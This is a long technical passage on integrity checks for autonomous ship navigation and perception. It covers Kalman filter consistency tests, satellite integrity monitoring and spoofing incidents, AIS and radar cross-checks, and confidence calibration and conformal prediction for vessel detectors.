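A consistent filter's NIS exceeds the 95% limit about once in twenty steps, so a single high value is weak evidence of a problem. An average over many steps is more informative. Over 50 steps with two coordinates, the sum of the NIS values has 100 degrees of freedom, and a consistent filter's average has a 95% chance of lying between 1.48 and 2.59. If the real errors are 20% larger than stated, single values exceed the 95% limit of 5.99 about 12% of the time instead of 5%, which is easy to overlook, but the expected average rises to 2 × 1.2² = 2.88, which is outside the range. An average above the range indicates overconfidence,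 and one below it indicates underconfidence.

Trackers complicate this by ignoring echoes that fall outside a region around the prediction, called a gate, since these probably come from waves or another vessel. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) shows that the average can't be interpreted in the usual way after gating, because the gate has removed the largest residuals. With two coordinates and a gate at 5.99, a perfectly tuned filter averages 1.68 instead of 2, so it looks underconfident. The filter whose errors are 20 per cent larger than stated averages 2.02, close to the standard value for a well-tuned filter. A designer who uses a gate should compare the average with the gated value, and should also count the rejected echoes, whose share more than doubles in this example.

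A second statistic, the normalised estimation error squared (NEES), compares the estimate with the truth. It is eᵀP⁻¹e, where e is the true state minus the estimate, and its average should equal the number of estimated quantities. Since it needs the true state, engineers mostly calculate it in simulation. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) describes running a filter many times against a simulated truth, with fresh random noise each time, and comparing the averages of both statistics with upper and lower bounds. The simulation in *Weak in the NEES?* (2018) is more detailed than the filter's model, so that the tuning has to allow for what the filter's model omits.

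The two statistics can differ widely. Suppose every satellite fix is 8 metres too far to port, and the ship has no other source of position. After a few minutes, the estimate and each prediction are also about 8 metres too far to port. The predictions therefore agree with the fixes, and the NIS averages one, as it should for one coordinate. But the NEES averages (64 + 5.76)/5.76, or about 12. Under way, the ship can calculate only the NIS.

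A slow drift is nearly as hard to see. At 0.1 metres a second, the fixes move one metre further from the truth with each step. With K = 0.36, the residual settles at 1/0.36, or about 2.8 metres, well within its normal scatter of 5 metres. A cumulative sum could detect this lasting shift, but many navigation filters also estimate the water current and would treat the shift as a cross-current of a fifth of a knot. The residual would then return to zero while the ship continued towards the edge of the channel.

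### Integrity monitoring in the receiver

A satellite receiver can also check its signals before they reach the filter. It measures its distance to each satellite from the signal's travel time. It must solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and the error of its own clock, so four satellites are enough for a position, and any further satellite provides a check. The International Maritime Organization's *Revised Maritime Policy and Requirements for a Future Global Navigation Satellite System* (2002) calls this check receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) and notes that GPS itself gives no instantaneous warning when it malfunctions.

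Near an approximate position, the measured distances y satisfy

y = Gx + e

where x holds the four unknowns, e the measurement errors, and G depends on the directions to the satellites. The receiver finds the x̂ that fits the distances best and calculates the residuals r = y − Gx̂. If nothing is wrong, and each distance has a standard deviation of σ, the sum of the squared residuals divided by σ² follows a chi-square distribution with n − 4 degrees of freedom for n satellites. With four satellites the fit is always perfect, so there is nothing to test. With five, the receiver can detect that one satellite is faulty. With six, it can drop each in turn and keep the set of five that agree, which excludes the faulty one.

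Suppose six satellites are in view, σ is 5 metres, and the designer accepts one false alarm in 100,000 tests. The limit for the chi-square sum is 23, so the alarm sounds when the square root of the summed squared residuals exceeds 24 metres. Because noise can partly mask a fault, it must contribute about 39 metres to the residuals for the receiver to detect it 999 times in 1,000.

What matters to the ship is how far a fault of that size moves the position. In a favourable arrangement of satellites, each metre in the residuals may correspond to half a metre of horizontal error, while in a poor one it may correspond to a full metre. The largest horizontal error that a fault could cause while probably escaping detection is the protection level, here about 20 metres in the first arrangement and 39 in the second. The receiver compares it with the alert limit, the largest error that the operation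 can tolerate without an alarm. The IMO set these limits:

| Operation | Alert limit |
|---|---|
| Ocean, coastal waters, port approaches, restricted and inland waters | 25 m |
| Automatic collision avoidance | 25 m |
| Navigation in port | 2.5 m |
| Automatic docking | 0.25 m |

The cargo ship can rely on the check in its channel if the protection level is 20 metres, but not if it is 39 metres, even when the residuals are tiny. In the second case, the receiver should report that it cannot verify the position. For each operation in the table, the IMO also requires an alarm within ten seconds, and a probability of no more than one in 100,000 per three hours that an excessive error fails to trigger one. That limit equals one such failure in about 34 years of continuous running. The IMO adopted these figures in 2001 as requirements for a future system, and they are not measurements of what receivers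 achieve.

RAIM works against a single faulty satellite because that satellite's measured distance is inconsistent with the others. Spoofing, the broadcast of false satellite signals, need not create any inconsistency. A spoofer can shift the ship's computed position by Δ by changing the measured distances by exactly GΔ. The measurements become G(x + Δ) + e, the best fit moves by Δ, and the residuals don't change. Adding satellites doesn't help if the spoofer imitates all of them, and neither does lowering the alarm threshold.

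### When interference misleads ships

Jamming drowns out satellite signals with noise, and the resulting loss of position is at least a clear sign of trouble. But jamming is often the first step in spoofing. In Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind*, Ramsey Faragher, director of the Royal Institute of Navigation, explains that jamming first makes a receiver lose the true satellites. The receiver then searches for anything resembling their signals and locks on to false ones that are stronger than the noise.

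Such interference is now common in and around war zones. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) reports that the intelligence firm Windward counted more than 1,100 commercial ships with disrupted navigation in Gulf waters on 28 February 2026, within a day of the first US and Israeli strikes on Iran. The ships' systems placed them at airports, at a nuclear power plant and on Iranian land. By 3 March, Lloyd's List Intelligence had logged 1,735 events affecting 655 vessels. The events typically lasted three to four hours.

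A better-documented case occurred far from any war. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes the night of 29 January 2026, when seven ships approaching Long Beach radioed the traffic service that they had lost GPS. Within the same hour, aircraft and fixed reference stations on land recorded anomalies. The AIS broadcasts of at least seven vessels showed sudden jumps in position. A container ship's reported speed briefly exceeded 100 knots, a tanker's exceeded 30, and another vessel stopped transmitting for nearly an hour. The weather was clear and every ship reached port safely. According to the minutes of the local harbour safety committee, the likely cause was a GPS test. The article is an editorial arguing for more concern about interference, but radio reports, ship broadcasts, aircraft and ground stations all show problems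 in the same hour.

Accidents are harder to attribute to interference. Faragher counts two groundings and one collision due to interference in 2025. The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground off Jeddah on 10 May that year, and gCaptain reports complaints from ships in the Red Sea of interference lasting several hours the day before. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* relies on outside analysts for the attribution and notes that the owner had not publicly confirmed the cause. When the tankers *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn* collided a month later, the owner of *Front Eagle* called it a navigational incident unrelated to the regional conflict. Lloyd's List reports that interference had affected that ship's AIS more than 24 hours earlier, but this is weak evidence that interference caused the collision.

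The jumps off California would be easy for software to catch. At 100 knots a position moves 51 metres in a second, which gives a NIS above 100 against an expected scatter of 5 metres. Continuing to reject false fixes is harder, because the filter must then rely on compass and speed log, and in the earlier example its variance grows by 3.24 every ten seconds. A steady false fix 40 metres from the true position starts with a NIS of 40²/25 = 64. After about 20 minutes the prediction is so uncertain that the same fix scores less than 3.84, the 95% limit for one coordinate, and the filter accepts it even though it is still 40 metres off. After rejecting a source, the ship therefore needs evidence from another sensor before it uses that source again.

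### Radar, depth, inertia and the chart

The IMO uses the term "craft autonomous integrity monitoring" for checking satellite signals against all other information available on board. MSCIO (2025), a European naval reporting centre, similarly advises crews to keep using traditional means of navigation where interference is likely.

Radar can measure the range and bearing of a charted lighthouse or pier without satellites. The range is usually more useful, because a one-degree bearing error at two nautical miles shifts the position 65 metres sideways. The cargo ship could notice a 60-metre displacement by measuring its range to two fixed objects in different directions.

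The vessel compares the depth measured by its echo sounder, corrected for the tide, with the charted depth at the reported position. If the seabed slopes by 1 in 50, a position error of 60 metres up or down the slope produces a depth difference of 1.2 metres. In a dredged channel with a flat bottom, a position error produces no depth difference until the ship is almost out of the channel.

Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation and are unaffected by radio interference, but their errors accumulate. A constant acceleration error of 0.001 metres per second squared produces a position error of 5 centimetres after ten seconds and 180 metres after ten minutes. A sensor with that error immediately shows a sudden jump in the reported position to be false, but it is too inaccurate to confirm a drift of 60 metres over ten minutes.

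The simplest check is to compare the position fix with the chart. If the ship is afloat, a fix that places it at an airport must be wrong. The chart also shows where buoys should be, so the vessel can use a camera or radar to test its position against them. But the chart itself may be wrong. The bulk carrier *Meshka* ran aground between Denmark and Sweden on 31 May 2025 with no interference involved. The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's *MESHKA* (2026) found that the ship's electronic chart lacked the detailed cells for the strait, so its planned route ran straight across a shoal. The crew passed several buoys that were missing from the chart before anyone asked why. When the system raised an alarm at the ten-metre depth contour, they acknowledged it and carried on. An autonomous vessel with the same chart could have found that its position, plan and display all agreed. Its software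 could have used the uncharted buoys to detect the problem, but only if its designers had made it treat an unexpected buoy as evidence against the chart as well as an object to avoid.

### AIS against radar

The software can apply the same kind of test as before to decide whether an AIS report and a radar track belong to one vessel. It first has to bring both positions to the same moment, since a ship making 14 knots travels 72 metres in the ten seconds that may separate two reports. It then takes the difference d between the positions and calculates dᵀ(P_A + P_R)⁻¹d, where P_A and P_R are the covariances of the AIS and radar positions. If the errors are independent and the result is below 5.99, the report and the track could plausibly belong to the same vessel.

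This comparison can also test the cargo ship's own position. Radar measures positions relative to the cargo ship, so the software adds the ship's own position to each measurement before comparing it with AIS. An error in that position therefore displaces every radar track by the same amount. Displacement of every track suggests an error in the cargo ship's own fix, while displacement of the ferry's track alone is more likely to come from an error in the ferry's AIS. A compass error causes displacements that grow with distance from the cargo ship.

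Suppose the AIS position has a standard deviation of 10 metres and the radar position one of 30 metres, measured across the channel. If their errors are independent, the difference between them has a variance of 100 + 900 = 1,000. The ferry's 60-metre gap, squared and divided by this variance, gives 3,600/1,000 = 3.6. This is just below the 95% limit for one coordinate, so random error could explain the gap. If four ships show the same gap and their errors are independent, the average gap has a variance of only 250 and the result is 14.4, which is strong evidence that random error is not the only cause. The check therefore offers much less protection in a quiet fairway with one ferry than in a busy one.

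The method fails if the interference shifts the position reported by every receiver in the area by the same amount, because the AIS positions and the ship's own position then move together and the gaps disappear. The lighthouse can still be used to detect the error, because it has a charted position and no satellite receiver. Interference can also leave no AIS position to compare. Hunt reports that it prevented AIS signals from some tankers in the Gulf from being received.

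### Whether a track is a real vessel

A covariance describes how accurately the software has located a vessel, on the assumption that there is a vessel. A row of breaking waves can produce a neat track with a small covariance and nothing behind it. Trackers therefore keep a separate number, the probability that the track is a real object, and update it with each sweep of the radar:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this result if the vessel is real) / (chance of this result if it is not)

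Suppose the radar receives an echo near a track's predicted position in 90 per cent of sweeps when a vessel is there, and in 10 per cent when there are only waves. Each echo multiplies the odds that the vessel is real by nine, and each sweep without one divides them by nine. A track that starts at even odds reaches a probability of 0.90 after one echo and 0.99 after two. Some trackers also reduce the probability slightly between sweeps, since a vessel may leave the area. The software confirms a track when the probability passes an upper limit and deletes it when the probability falls below a lower one. If a vessel turns away and its track continues along the old course, the missing echoes lower the probability until the software deletes the track.

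The result depends on the assumed chances, much as the covariance depends on Q and R. A kayak may return an echo in only 30 per cent of sweeps, typically three echoes and seven blanks in ten. If the software is set to 90 per cent, it multiplies the odds that the kayak is real by 9 for each echo and divides them by 9 for each blank. Even odds then fall to about 1 in 6,600, and the software deletes the kayak. At a setting of 30 per cent, each echo multiplies the odds by 3 and each blank by 0.7/0.9, which gives 4.6 to 1 in favour of a real object. When a container ship passes in front of a tracked boat, the chance of an echo drops to almost nothing, and a tracker that doesn't allow for this will count each blank sweep as evidence that the boat has gone.

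AIS reports enter the same calculation. A report that matches the radar track raises the odds. If a report places a ship close by and in open view of the radar, but the radar shows no echo there, that suggests the report is false.

### Training a controller to discount doubtful tracks

Most of these checks end in an alarm or a rejected measurement. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty*, instead feed the result into a collision-avoidance system for a small uncrewed vessel. For each nearby ship they calculate a trust factor:

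t = 1 / (‖P_f − P_m‖ + 1)

P_f is the covariance the Kalman filter outputs, and P_m is an estimate of the covariance of the filter's actual errors. The double bars measure the largest discrepancy between the two in any direction, after scaling position and velocity to comparable units. t is 1 when the two agree and falls to 0.5 when the discrepancy is 1. The system uses the lowest t among the ships that are close enough, or approaching soon enough, to matter.

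The actual errors are unknown under way, so the method infers P_m from the residuals, which scatter more than S predicts when the noise model is wrong. Like the NIS, the trust factor t therefore misses a steady bias that leaves the residuals normal, and it stays near 1. Unlike the NIS, it responds to the absolute difference between the reported and actual variances, so it can also miss a large relative error when both are small. If the reported variance is 0.01 and the actual variance is 0.04, the filter reports half the actual standard deviation, yet t is still 0.97.

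The controller is trained by reinforcement learning, improving through trial and error to earn rewards. One of its networks, the critic, learns to predict future reward from the estimated positions of the traffic. Zhang and colleagues multiply the critic's training error by the trust factor t, so an example with t = 0.2 counts a fifth as much as a reliable one. The trust factor is used only during training. When the vessel is under way, a separate safety layer adjusts the controller's commands using the filter's covariance, enlarged wherever P_m exceeds it. This layer also checks whether the vessel could still brake or turn in time, so it permits some courses that a simpler collision test would forbid.

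The tests were simulated, with vessels two metres long in an area 32 metres square. In the first test, the vessel met three to six ships. For three seconds in each run, the measurement noise had ten times its usual standard deviation and the measurements arrived two seconds late, while the filter kept its normal settings. Zhang and colleagues trained each learning method five times from different random starts and ran each trained version through 800 encounters. They ran the optimisation controller, which does not learn, through 800 encounters once.

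| Method | Mean success rate | Spread between trainings (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Critic weighted by the trust factor | 91.38% | 4.2 points |
| Hetero-PPO, whose critic estimates its own noise | 86.13% | 12.6 points |
| Lag-U, another learning method | 81.95% | 2.9 points |
| MSE-PPO, with a conventional critic | 79.73% | 11.6 points |
| DRL-VO, learning with collision geometry | 76.45% | 2.7 points |
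| COLREGs-MPCC, an optimisation controller | 33.63% | – |

Hetero-PPO is the closest comparison, because the new training rule becomes an ordinary noise-estimating one when t is fixed at 1. The difference in success rate between the two methods was not statistically significant. The new method did have a statistically significant advantage over the other four, but those differ from it in more than the trust factor, so the trust factor's contribution to the success rate remains unproven.

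The second test compared safety layers on the trained controller, with 200 encounters for each number of ships from three to ten. Overall, the controller succeeded in 83.63 per cent of encounters with no safety layer, 88.00 per cent with an existing layer called CBF-VO, and 93.63 per cent with the new one. With ten ships, four more than in training, it succeeded in 82.0 per cent of encounters with the new layer and 68.5 per cent with CBF-VO. The methods in the table were not tested with ten ships, so the 82.0 per cent is evidence for the safety layer rather than for trust-weighted learning. That figure comes from 200 encounters, so the true rate could be roughly 76 to 87 per cent from sampling error alone.

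Success here means reaching the goal without a collision or a timeout, which is a weak measure of good seamanship. Zhang and colleagues separately measured the share of head-on and give-way encounters that the vessel handled as the COLREGs require. With ten ships, the new layer raised that share from 47.5 to 53.0 per cent, so the vessel still mishandled almost half of them.

The simulated ships all held a straight course at constant speed, as the filter assumed, so the only errors came from the measurements. Real vessels turn, slow down and react to one another, often in the middle of an encounter, and a turn makes the residuals grow just as noisy measurements do. The trust factor would fall in either case, so it can't be used to tell a turn from noisy measurements. Zhang and colleagues list turning and accelerating ships as future work. They also treat the vessel's own position as exact,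 so the test doesn't cover a drifting satellite fix like the one carrying the cargo ship out of its channel.

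## Confidence in what the cameras, radar and lidar detect

A tracker can follow only what a detector has found. On the cargo ship in the fog, the camera software still assigns confidence scores to detections in grey images. To use those scores, the ship's system needs data on how often a detection with a score of 0.9 is correct. It also needs a rough estimate of how many vessels the detector has missed.

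### From an image to a score

A neural detector is a program with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets using labelled images. It turns a camera image into thousands of candidate boxes. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) describes such a detector for landing aircraft. Each box has the coordinates of two opposite corners, an objectness score for how likely it is to contain any object, and a probability for each class of object. The confidence score is the objectness multiplied by the class probability, so a box with an objectness of 0.95 and a probability of 0.9 for "ferry" scores 0.855.

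Several boxes usually cover the same ship. The software compares them by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Where boxes overlap heavily, it keeps only the one with the highest score. It then deletes every box that scores below a set threshold.

The class probabilities often come from a formula called softmax. The network calculates a number z for each class, and the probability of class k is:

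p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_j)

If the numbers for ferry, tug and buoy are 5, 2 and 1, the ferry's probability is 0.94. Doubling the numbers raises it to 0.997. The results look like probabilities because they always add up to one, but the formula doesn't tie them to how often the network is right. Training can keep widening the gaps between the numbers after the network classifies its training images correctly, which raises the highest score without improving accuracy on new images. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (Becktor, Schöller and colleagues, 2023) notes that softmax scores are commonly overconfident.

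### Calibration

A detector is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90 per cent of the detections with a score of 0.9 are correct. Checking this requires images in which people have marked the true objects. A detection usually counts as correct if its class matches and its intersection over union (IoU) with the marked box exceeds a limit such as 0.5. The same limit is much harder to meet for distant ships because they appear smaller in the image. If a box is seven pixels too far to one side, the IoU is 0.93 for a ship 200 pixels wide but only 0.48 for one 20 pixels wide.

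Suppose a detector produces 200 detections with a confidence of 0.9, and 150 of them are right. The observed accuracy is 0.75, so the gap is 0.15. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts all detections into bins by confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of detections:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

n_m is the number of detections in bin m, and N is the total. If a second bin holds 300 detections with an average confidence of 0.6, and 195 of them are correct, its gap is 0.05. The ECE is then 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.09. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Perception in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) also uses the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin, 0.15 in this example.

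These figures are unreliable for bins with few detections. In a bin of 200, the observed accuracy has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a gap of 15 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. In a bin of 20, the standard error is about 10 points, and chance could easily produce the same gap.

A low ECE can also hide errors that cancel within a bin. Suppose 200 detections each have a confidence of 0.75 and 150 are right, so the detector looks perfectly calibrated. If 98 of 100 large-ship detections were right but only 52 of 100 small-boat detections were, the detector is badly overconfident about small boats. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) found a similar problem in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, where one detector's calibration error grew towards the edges of the image. Designers of a ship's detector should therefore check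 calibration separately by object size, distance and position in the image.

### Correcting the scores

Recalibration adjusts the scores using labelled images the detector was not trained on. Using the training images would make the detector look more accurate than it is. In the example above, the simplest correction is to replace 0.9 with 0.75. Isotonic regression extends this to the whole range of scores by fitting a curve that never falls as the original score rises.

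Temperature scaling divides every z by a single number T, chosen to make the scores fit the held-out results. For a yes-or-no score, T = 2 takes the square root of the odds. A score of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (3 to 1), and 0.99 becomes 0.91. The detections stay in the same order of confidence, so this correction doesn't help the detector distinguish ships from waves.

The published evidence for recalibrating detectors comes mostly from roads and everyday photographs. *Can We Trust You?* (Feng, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2019) found that a road detector using lidar was miscalibrated, and that three recalibration methods substantially reduced the error. *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues) tested recalibration on street photographs with artificial fog, among other data. According to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026),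 isotonic regression cut calibration error from 18.5 to 10.0 per cent, on a measure that also accounts for box position. The fog still made the boxes less accurate.

### Noise in the data and ignorance in the model

A score of 0.5 can have two causes. A vessel three miles away may cover only a dozen pixels, too few to show whether it is a tug or a fishing boat. This uncertainty comes from noise in the data and is called aleatoric. A closer view or a longer lens will resolve it, but more training images won't. The image may instead be sharp but show a type of boat that was rare in the training set. This uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's training and is called epistemic, and more training images can reduce it.

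A deep ensemble compares several networks to estimate the uncertainty caused by limited training data. The designer trains the same kind of network perhaps five times, each from different random starting weights. While the vessel is under way, the software runs all five on each image, matches the boxes that cover the same object, and averages their scores. If the networks disagree, the training data were not enough to determine the answer.

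The average has to include networks that found nothing. If three of five networks each find a boat with a confidence of 0.9, averaging only those three scores gives 0.9, but dividing their sum by five gives 0.54. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) divides by the full size of the ensemble for this reason.

Monte Carlo dropout gets several answers from one network. During training, dropout switches off randomly chosen units so that the network doesn't rely too much on any one of them. Software normally turns dropout off after training, but in the Monte Carlo version it leaves dropout on and runs the same image through the network many times, switching off different units each time. The mean of the answers is the prediction, and their spread indicates uncertainty from gaps in the network's training. *Forward-Looking Sonar Patch Matching*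 (2021) used 20 passes on each pair of underwater sonar images, with a 20 per cent chance of switching off each unit.

The two kinds of uncertainty can be separated using entropy, H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k, which measures how evenly the probabilities p_k are spread. The entropy of the average prediction measures the total uncertainty, and the average entropy of the separate predictions measures the noise. The difference, called mutual information, measures the ignorance. The table shows two cases in which four networks classify an object as a kayak or a buoy.

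| Probability of "kayak" from each network | Average | Total | Noise | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |

Deep ensembles generally outperform Monte Carlo dropout because their networks' errors are less alike, according to work cited in *Reliable uncertainty quantification for 2D/3D anatomical landmark localization using multi-output conformal prediction* (2025). Both methods need more computation than a single network. If each pass takes 50 milliseconds, ten passes in sequence take half a second. A car on a motorway travels about 14 metres in that time, but a ship at ten knots travels 2.6 metres, so the delay matters less at sea.

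Neither method catches an error that all the predictions share. Five networks trained on the same clear-weather images may all classify the same patch of fog as open water with high confidence.

### A test on ships, buoys and kayaks

Becktor and colleagues tested Monte Carlo dropout on images for the *GreenHopper* harbour bus. Their SHIPS dataset has 10,989 training images and 3,036 test images in seven classes, including commercial vessels, sailing boats with sails up or down, buoys, and people or kayaks. With ten passes per image, the network classified 97.3 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 97.6 per cent for a network without dropout.

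The benefit was in the uncertainty estimates: mutual information was about seven times as high for wrongly classified images as for correctly classified ones, so it could help identify doubtful classifications. When the experimenters added a training method intended to reduce overconfidence, the ratio fell to about two. They describe their networks as well calibrated but report no calibration error, so the test is better evidence for using mutual information than for relying on the networks' confidence scores.

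An accuracy of 97.3 per cent also means about 81 errors. Only 170 of the test images showed people or kayaks, so if all the errors fell in that class, nearly half of those images would have been misclassified. Each image already contained an object to classify, so the test could not measure how often a detector would miss one.

*Uncertainty-Aware Maritime Point Cloud Detector (U-MPCD) for Autonomous Surface Vehicles* (2026) used real river traffic to test a lidar detector that estimates its own uncertainty. The data came from four days of surveying along about 11.4 kilometres of the Thames in central London. The river has many types and sizes of boat, but the researchers collected the data in normal survey conditions, so the test gives little evidence of how the detector would perform in dense fog or heavy seas.

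### Conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction uses past errors to put a margin around new predictions. It works with any detector and doesn't assume that the errors follow a particular distribution. For a 10 per cent error rate and 99 calibration cases, the steps are:

1. Collect 99 labelled images of ships that were not used in training.
2. Run the detector on each image and record how many pixels its box must grow on every side to contain the whole ship.
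3. Sort these 99 error scores from smallest to largest.
4. Calculate (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 90, rounding up if necessary, and take the 90th smallest score.
5. Under way, enlarge each new box by that number of pixels on every side.

If the new ship comes from the same conditions as the 99 calibration ships, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked together. It has at least a 90 per cent chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score, in which case the enlarged box contains the ship. A very low error rate can require more calibration data than is available. For a rate of 0.5 per cent, the formula requires the 100th smallest score, but there are only 99. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024), which applies the method to robot navigation, sets the margin to infinity in such cases.

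Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, instead calculate a separate margin for each side of the box. To keep the total error rate at 10 per cent, they allow 2.5 per cent per side, so with 99 cases they take the 98th smallest score. They also widen the margins for boxes that the network estimates to be noisy and narrow them for clearer ones. On three road datasets, this improved the IoU by up to 19 per cent without reducing coverage.

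The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets and new cases. A particular set of 99 can easily produce a true coverage of 87 or 93 per cent. Coverage can also differ between types of vessel. If it is 95 per cent for large ships and 70 per cent for small boats, and one vessel in five is a small boat, the average is still 90 per cent.

A guarantee calibrated in clear weather no longer holds in fog, because the errors come from different conditions. Suppose the error in a box's edge is normally distributed around zero, and its size is the conformal score. If fog doubles the standard deviation, a margin that failed in 10 per cent of cases now fails in 41 per cent, but the software still displays the same margin and nominal guarantee. Recalibrating with a thousand images from one foggy morning doesn't fully solve the problem, since they may show the same few ships in nearly the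 same conditions.

### Ships with no score

When the detector misses a vessel, it produces no box and so no confidence score that could trigger a low-confidence alarm. The expected calibration error (ECE) also covers only reported detections, so a detector could have an ECE of zero and still miss many vessels.

*Towards Building Self Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023) shows that the rates of wrong boxes and missed objects can differ widely on roads. On images from a dataset it was not trained on, one detector missed 58.1 per cent of the objects at the chosen threshold, although only 13.2 per cent of its boxes were wrong, according to figures Taylor and colleagues report. To address such problems, Oksuz and colleagues want a detector to estimate its uncertainty about the whole scene as well as about each box.

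A detector can also learn the wrong cue. *Hull First, Wake Second* (2026) examines whether a detector's confidence that a vessel is present comes from the hull or the wake. A detector that relies on the wake might miss a drifting boat, which leaves no wake.

Later processing can discard an object even after a sensor has detected it. Software often ignores lidar echoes from places that its map marks as land or quay. *Near-Shore Mapping for Detection and Tracking of Vessels* (2025) describes how the software can map a moored boat as part of the quay, so that an approaching ferry may not detect the boat when it starts to move. The paper proposes using a camera with the lidar to keep movable objects out of the map.

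Recent conformal methods include missed objects by calibrating the confidence threshold itself. For each calibration image, the designer calculates the fraction of true objects missed at a given threshold. A lower threshold keeps more boxes, so it normally misses fewer objects. The method chooses the highest threshold that satisfies

(sum of the missed fractions + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 allows for the worst case, in which the detector misses everything in the next image. With 99 images and α = 0.10, the missed fractions may add up to at most 9, an average of about 9.1 per cent per image.

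Andéol, Mossina and colleagues tested this approach on COCO in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025), using 2,500 images for calibration and 2,500 for testing. They set a limit of 2 per cent for the average shortage of boxes, and one detector achieved 1.8 per cent while keeping about 19 boxes per image. But this measure compares only the number of boxes with the number of objects. If a detector missed two ships and drew two false boxes in the same image, the measure would show no shortage, so the method relies on a later step to check where the boxes are.

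Taylor and colleagues used a stricter measure, which counts an object as found only if a box matches its position and class. They tested it on road images, with a limit of 20 per cent of objects missed. A single threshold for all weather failed in fog, and a threshold based on clear days failed at night.

| Test images | Images used to set the threshold | Objects missed | False alarms per image |
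|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | All weather together | 25.1% | – |
| Fog, rain, snow or sand | The same weather | 18.8–19.4% | 1.6–6.2 |
| Night | Clear days | 28–36% | – |
| Night | The same night conditions | Within the 20% limit | 43–117 |

Separate thresholds restored the limit, but 117 false alarms per image would overwhelm a collision-avoidance system unless a tracker could remove most of them. The method also requires an estimate of the current weather, and the team's camera-based weather estimators could not reliably identify fog. Even a correct "fog" label may be too broad, because detection accuracy depends on how thick the fog is. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Birkental and Mohammadi Ziabari, 2026) added ten levels of artificial fog to images of drones. A standard measure of detection accuracy fell by 96 per cent between clear air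 and the thickest fog, and much of that loss occurred in light to moderate fog.

A threshold cannot recover a ship if the detector produced no candidate box for it. Taylor and colleagues report that an earlier study of railway signals could not meet its limit with two of its three detectors, because enlarging boxes does not help when an image has no boxes.

If the scores are calibrated, a designer can choose the threshold by weighing missed ships against false alarms. Suppose one missed ship is as bad as λ false alarms. Measured in false alarms, the expected loss is λp from deleting a box with probability p of being real and 1 − p from keeping it. The software should therefore keep the box if p is at least 1/(1 + λ). For λ = 9, the threshold is 0.1.

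### Checking the view

The software can also check whether the images are good enough for detection. *Enhancing the dependability of autonomous surface vehicles through robustness benchmarking* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues) found that detectors for autonomous vessels are often susceptible to blur, noise, bad weather and objects blocking the view. A test summarised in *Inland Waterway Object Detection in Multi-environment* (2025) used 15 kinds of image distortion and found similar weaknesses in real-time detectors.

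Salt on a lens stays in the same part of the image while the scene behind it moves. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2008), in *Self-detection of optical contamination or occlusion in vehicle vision systems*, use this to find dirt on vehicle cameras. Their program adds up the differences between successive images to find regions that don't change, then checks whether those regions have blurred edges, as dirt close to the lens does.

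At sea, this check could mistake a ship on a collision course for salt on the lens. Such a ship keeps a nearly constant bearing, so it stays in almost the same place in the image if the cargo ship holds its heading. Fog can also blur its edges, making it look more like salt. The software could tell the two apart when the cargo ship rolls and pitches, because this moves the other ship in the image but not the salt.

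*SoilingNet* (2019), also about road vehicles, proposes using the location and severity of the dirt to reduce confidence only in the affected part of the image, and to trigger cleaning. For a ship, lowering the scores of existing detection boxes would not be enough, because a blocked area may have none, so the software should mark those bearings as unobserved. *Integrity Assessment of Maritime Object Detection Impacted by Partial Camera Obstruction* studies how a partly blocked lens affects ship detection with a single camera.

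Glare is easier to recognise because it drives pixels to their maximum brightness. The software can also use the time and the vessel's position and heading to predict where the sun will appear. Fog reduces contrast roughly exponentially with distance. If 5 per cent of an object's contrast remains at 300 metres, about 22 per cent remains at 150 metres. The software can therefore estimate how far the camera can see from the contrast of a charted buoy at a known distance.

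Image-quality checks have worked on real marine surveys. In *Remote Awareness of Image Quality for Multiweek Shore Launched AUV Surveys*, operators used information about image quality to change an underwater vehicle's task during its mission, without recovering it, and obtained better seabed images than they otherwise would have.

Sea clutter, the echoes from waves, degrades radar much as a dirty lens degrades a camera. Many radars set the detection threshold at a multiple of the average echo nearby, which keeps the false-alarm rate steady. Suppose the strengths of the echoes from both waves and boats follow exponential distributions. To give one false alarm in 10,000 tests, the threshold must be 9.2 times the average wave echo. A boat whose average echo is 15 times as strong as the waves' then has a 56 per cent chance of detection in each sweep. If the wave echoes double in strength, that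 chance drops to 34 per cent. The false-alarm rate stays the same, so the ship has to monitor the clutter level to notice the loss.

### When sensors disagree

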